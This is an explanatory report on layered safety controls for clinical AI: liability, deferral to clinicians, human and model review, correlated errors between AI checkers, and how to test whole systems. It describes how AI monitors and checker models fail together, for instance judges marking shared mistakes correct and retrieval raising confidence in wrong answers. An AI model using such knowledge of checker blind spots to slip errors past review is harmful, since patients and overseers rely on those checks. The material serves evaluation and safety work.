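Whether this is fair to a doctor depends on the error. The doctor in the nitrofurantoin case could have caught the mistake by opening the source and checking the week of pregnancy. A doctor is much less likely to catch an error caused by a false document in the search index if the provider hides the reasoning trace. The developer is better placed to prevent that error because it controls the index and can run a monitor on the trace.

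Provider groups made a similar argument to the FDA in October 2026. They want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have a financial interest in that outcome. Removing all liability from doctors would also weaken their incentive to check the devices' output, and a developer can't know facts about a patient that nobody gave the software.

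A new EU product liability directive will make claims against developers easier. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to show that a defective product caused their injury, but not that the developer was negligent. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A hospital may share responsibility, since it often chooses the tool and sets the doctor's workload. If it gives a doctor one minute to approve each AI-written message, the doctor doesn't have time to open the sources and check the patient's record, however clearly the software displays them.

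## How much error is left when the controls are combined?

The combined controls probably leave more errors than their separate test results suggest, because they tend to miss the same mistakes and clinicians add some of their own. In the invented example below, deferral catches half of a model's 100 errors and reviewers correct 40% of the rest, yet 75 errors remain. Nobody seems to have measured how much error is left in a real, complete system.

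### When protection multiplies

If deferral alone catches 50% of errors and review alone catches 40%, multiplying the miss rates leaves 30 of every 100 errors. This estimate holds only if the errors that get past deferral are as easy for reviewers to catch as errors in general. They are probably harder, because deferral removes the answers that look doubtful.

Suppose reviewers correct 70% of doubtful errors and 10% of confident ones. In a test with 50 of each, they correct 40% overall. If deferral then removes all the doubtful errors, the same reviewers correct only 10% of the 50 confident ones, and 45 errors remain.

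Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers that both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. In the worst case, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so both accept 5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found between the written verdicts of pairs of language models, both accept 2.1%, about four times the independent rate.

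One reason medical safeguards can fail together is that they examine the same text. In the nitrofurantoin example, the link to NICE can pass an automatic check and reassure the clinician, while the missing warning goes unnoticed.

One control can also weaken another. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how consistently it repeated its answer.

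| Average over 34 models | No search | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73.5% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| High-risk errors | 12.0% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| High-risk errors with confidence of 80% or more | 8.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% |

If a system abstained whenever its confidence fell below 80%, it would stop about a third of its high-risk errors when it didn't use search, but only about a fifth when it used multi-step search. Multi-step search made these errors slightly less common but raised the system's confidence in them, so just as many would get past the threshold as without search. A single search did better on both error frequency and confidence, so retrieval doesn't always have this effect.

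If abstention and evidence search are both triggered by disagreement among a model's answers, neither will catch an error that all the answers share. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system in which a small model answers each question eight times and searches for evidence only if the answers differ. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and 100 of those shared answers were wrong.

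The researchers then had the system look for evidence against its unanimous answers. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, and right answers changed 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. At those rates, if 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, the search would flag 19 to 36 of the errors, along with 29 to 48 correct answers. This is a modest gain, but checking for agreement alone would have missed all of these errors.

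Reviewers may also check less carefully if a system rarely abstains and is usually right, or if it defers so often that they get tired. A hospital therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors after it changes the abstention threshold.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. It defers 200 to clinicians, including 50 it would have gotten wrong. The clinicians answer those 200 and review the model's 800 answers, of which 50 are wrong and 750 right.

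| Source of error | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians answer a deferred question wrongly | 15% of 200 | 30 |
| Reviewers fail to correct a wrong answer | 60% of 50 | 30 |
| Reviewers overturn a right answer | 2% of 750 | 15 |
| Total | | 75 |

The simple multiplication gave 30 because it left out the 45 errors that clinicians make on deferred questions and on answers that were already right.

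If reviewers correct 10% of the wrong answers, 90 errors remain, because review fixes five answers and makes 15 correct answers wrong. Reviewers must correct 30% of the wrong answers to fix as many as they spoil. In the simulation with AI-written messages to patients, no more than 35% of the doctors caught any one error, so assuming 40% may be optimistic.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

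| Figure | What it depends on | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes 100 errors | The model, its sources and the difficulty of the questions | With 50 errors, half of them deferred, about 60 remain |
| The 200 deferred questions include 50 errors | How well the signal of doubt separates wrong answers from right ones | Random deferral would include 20 errors, and about 92 would remain |
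| Clinicians err on 15% of deferred questions | Their expertise, their time and what they know about the patient | At 5%, 55 remain |
| Reviewers correct 40% of wrong answers | Whether they check the sources and know the field, and how visible the error is | At 10%, 90 remain |
| Reviewers overturn 2% of right answers | How much they distrust the model, and how sure they are of their own view | At 4%, 90 remain |

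The first row shows what can happen when a hospital upgrades the model and keeps everything else the same. The better model alone makes 50 errors, but the whole system still makes about 60. The hospital would need to defer fewer questions, or different ones.

### Learning which cases to pass on

Deferring a question helps only if the clinician is more likely than the model to answer it correctly, but a confidence threshold depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose the model in the example defers another 200 questions, on which it would have made 15 errors. If clinicians get 15% of these wrong too, they make 30 errors, and the total rises from 75 to about 92. Clinicians may do better on these easier questions, but a hospital would have to measure their accuracy to know.

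Learned deferral addresses this by training a separate program, a router, on past cases with known outcomes. The router compares how well the AI and the clinicians did on similar cases, and sends each new case to whichever seems more likely to be right. An early medical example is CoDoC, which helps interpret medical images. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms in one hypothetical scenario based on existing data. CoDoC worked with tools that score images, not with models that write answers.

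*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) adapts deferral to language models. Its system reads a medical report, estimates the probability that a disorder is present, and defers the cases closest to 50%. It also gives the clinician the best reason for and against the diagnosis. In one example, a spinal MRI report described a narrowed opening that was compressing a nerve but didn't name the condition, and the model estimated a 60% probability that it was present.

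The clinician gets a useful starting point, but the reasons come from the model that was uncertain about the case. The system also ranks cases only by the model's uncertainty, so it doesn't learn which cases clinicians handle better than the model.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) gives the router a third choice. The router can use the AI's reading of a chest X-ray, send the X-ray to a radiologist without the AI's advice, or send it with that advice. It can then withhold the advice in cases where it tends to mislead.

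The best router reached 97.5% accuracy while passing 38% of cases to a person, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who had AI advice on every case. A router without the third choice did no better than the AI or the radiologists alone.

The main dataset had only 324 images, and the researchers pooled several radiologists' readings into one artificial expert, so the result may not hold for a single doctor. A router given only the condition to check for, not the image, also reached 97.5%. It had apparently learned which reader was better at each condition rather than which patients were difficult. A hospital could use that knowledge, but it wouldn't help a router detect that a particular pregnant patient is at term.

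Most earlier research on learned deferral simulated the human readers, according to Sun and colleagues. Simulated readers don't get tired or start trusting the AI more after it performs well for a while, so those studies can't show how deferral affects the people who receive the deferred cases.

In a conversation, a system can also defer by waiting. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model to follow a clinician's conversation with a patient and decide at each point whether to name a diagnosis or wait for more evidence. Training penalised a wrong first diagnosis more than giving no diagnosis at all, and rewarded early correct diagnoses.

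The first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of simulated emergency calls and 51.2% of recorded history-taking exams. The training method did better than the alternatives the researchers applied to the same model, but on the exams the system still committed too soon or to the wrong diagnosis about half the time. This type of deferral can't replace human review because waiting doesn't bring in a second opinion.

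Routers that learn from doctors' past decisions can also learn to accept doctors' mistakes. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) scores a model by whether it chooses the same drugs as the treating physician. As the paper acknowledges, those choices also reflect which drugs were available and affordable. If the physician made a poor choice, a model that copies it counts as correct, and the router learns to accept the model's answers in similar cases.

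### Models that review models

A second model can check the first at little cost and without fatigue. The two versions of the NOHARM study give different impressions of how much this helps. In the 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues had a second model, and sometimes a third, revise the first one's advice to make it less harmful. The five best three-model teams scored 8 points higher on safety than the five best single models. But the researchers tried about 145 combinations and only about 30 single models, and the top five of a larger group tend to score higher partly by chance.

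The July 2026 version makes more cautious claims. It tested three ways of combining leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first model's answer, or one model merged several independent answers. Adding models didn't always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. When the final reviewer and team size were the same, reviewing a different model's answer raised the study's overall score by 2.6 points compared with self-review.

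Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch. A second model may also help by adding new suggestions. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so combining two incomplete plans can produce a more complete one even if neither model detects the other's mistakes.

Models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

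Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because two models that both give the correct answer are then both marked wrong. A model acting as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

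Choosing a checker from another family of models may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge general true-or-false statements and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and mixed pairs did slightly worse under a second way of reading the verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

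Voting has the same limit in medicine. Wind and colleagues formed four teams of three models, and on average the majority vote did no better than the team's best member. All three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without search and 6.5% when they received the same retrieved passages. If three models of average accuracy failed independently, all three would be wrong on only about 2% of questions, and they would choose the same wrong option even less often.

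The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error, and no model answered the worst of these correctly. Adding a third or fourth model is unlikely to correct such an error. A clinician might correct it, but would first have to doubt an answer on which all the models agree.

When two models agree, their stated reasons don't show whether they reached the answer independently. In tests by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the clinical concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. Stated reasons are a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, so two models that explain an answer differently may still have used the same shortcut. Their agreement would be good evidence for the answer if they had reached it by separate routes.

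### How to test the whole system

A useful test would follow each question until a decision reaches the patient. Researchers could randomly assign questions to the full system or to versions with one control switched off, and give some to clinicians working without AI. Comparing the errors left in each version would show how much each control adds when the others are already in place.

The test should include planted errors as well as the model's own. Some should be wrong recommendations with a real citation that appears to support them, and others should be answers with an essential warning removed. Planted errors need to be rare enough that reviewers behave as they would at work. If 5% of answers are wrong, researchers need 2,000 answers to observe 100 errors, far more answers than most trials of clinicians have included.

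To count omissions, experts need to list the necessary actions before they see the answers, as the NOHARM panels did. They also need to rate severity. NOHARM's overall score weights mild harms at 1, moderate harms at 8 and severe harms at 24.

Suppose one system leaves 75 errors, five severe and 70 mild, and another leaves 90, two severe and 88 mild. If a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, their weighted totals are 190 and 136, so the second system does better despite leaving more errors. The weights are partly arbitrary, however. Wu and colleagues chose them because they gave stable rankings of the models, not because a severe error causes 24 times as much harm. A test should therefore also report the number of errors at each severity level.

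A study that leaves out deferred cases can make a system look safer than it is. In the worked example, 45 of the 800 answered questions (5.6%) are wrong after review, but the error rate is 7.5% when the 200 deferred questions are included. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that there is no clinically validated standard for when to defer, and it treats deferral as a non-decision rather than a correct answer. For each deferred case, researchers running a live test could record whether anyone took it, what the clinician decided, and how long the patient waited.

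The results should also include reviewers' time. If a deferred question takes six minutes and a review takes one, the 1,000 questions need about 33 hours of clinicians' time. Cutting each review to 30 seconds would save almost seven hours, but reviewers might then correct a smaller share of the errors. Developers should fix the threshold for deferral before the test, because a threshold chosen afterwards to fit the results will look better than it would in a clinic. The epilepsy paper makes this point about its own thresholds, and adds that a clinic would have to keep checking them as its patients change.

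Between full tests, hospitals can run a check that takes less work because it needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give a model both a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. A hospital could do this with "nitrofurantoin is suitable at term" and "nitrofurantoin is unsuitable at term". The check misses models that accept the false statement and reject the true one.

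No published study seems to have combined retrieval, citations, selective deferral and clinician review and measured the remaining errors. The g-AMIE study by Vedadi and colleagues comes closest, covering everything from the patient's first message to the advice a physician approved. But g-AMIE withheld individual advice in every case, so the study couldn't show whether a system can identify the cases that need a doctor. The NOHARM trial scored doctors' final plans but didn't evaluate citations or include deferral. The later Penda trial followed real patients, but the model reviewed the clinicians' work, so the trial didn't test clinician review of a model.
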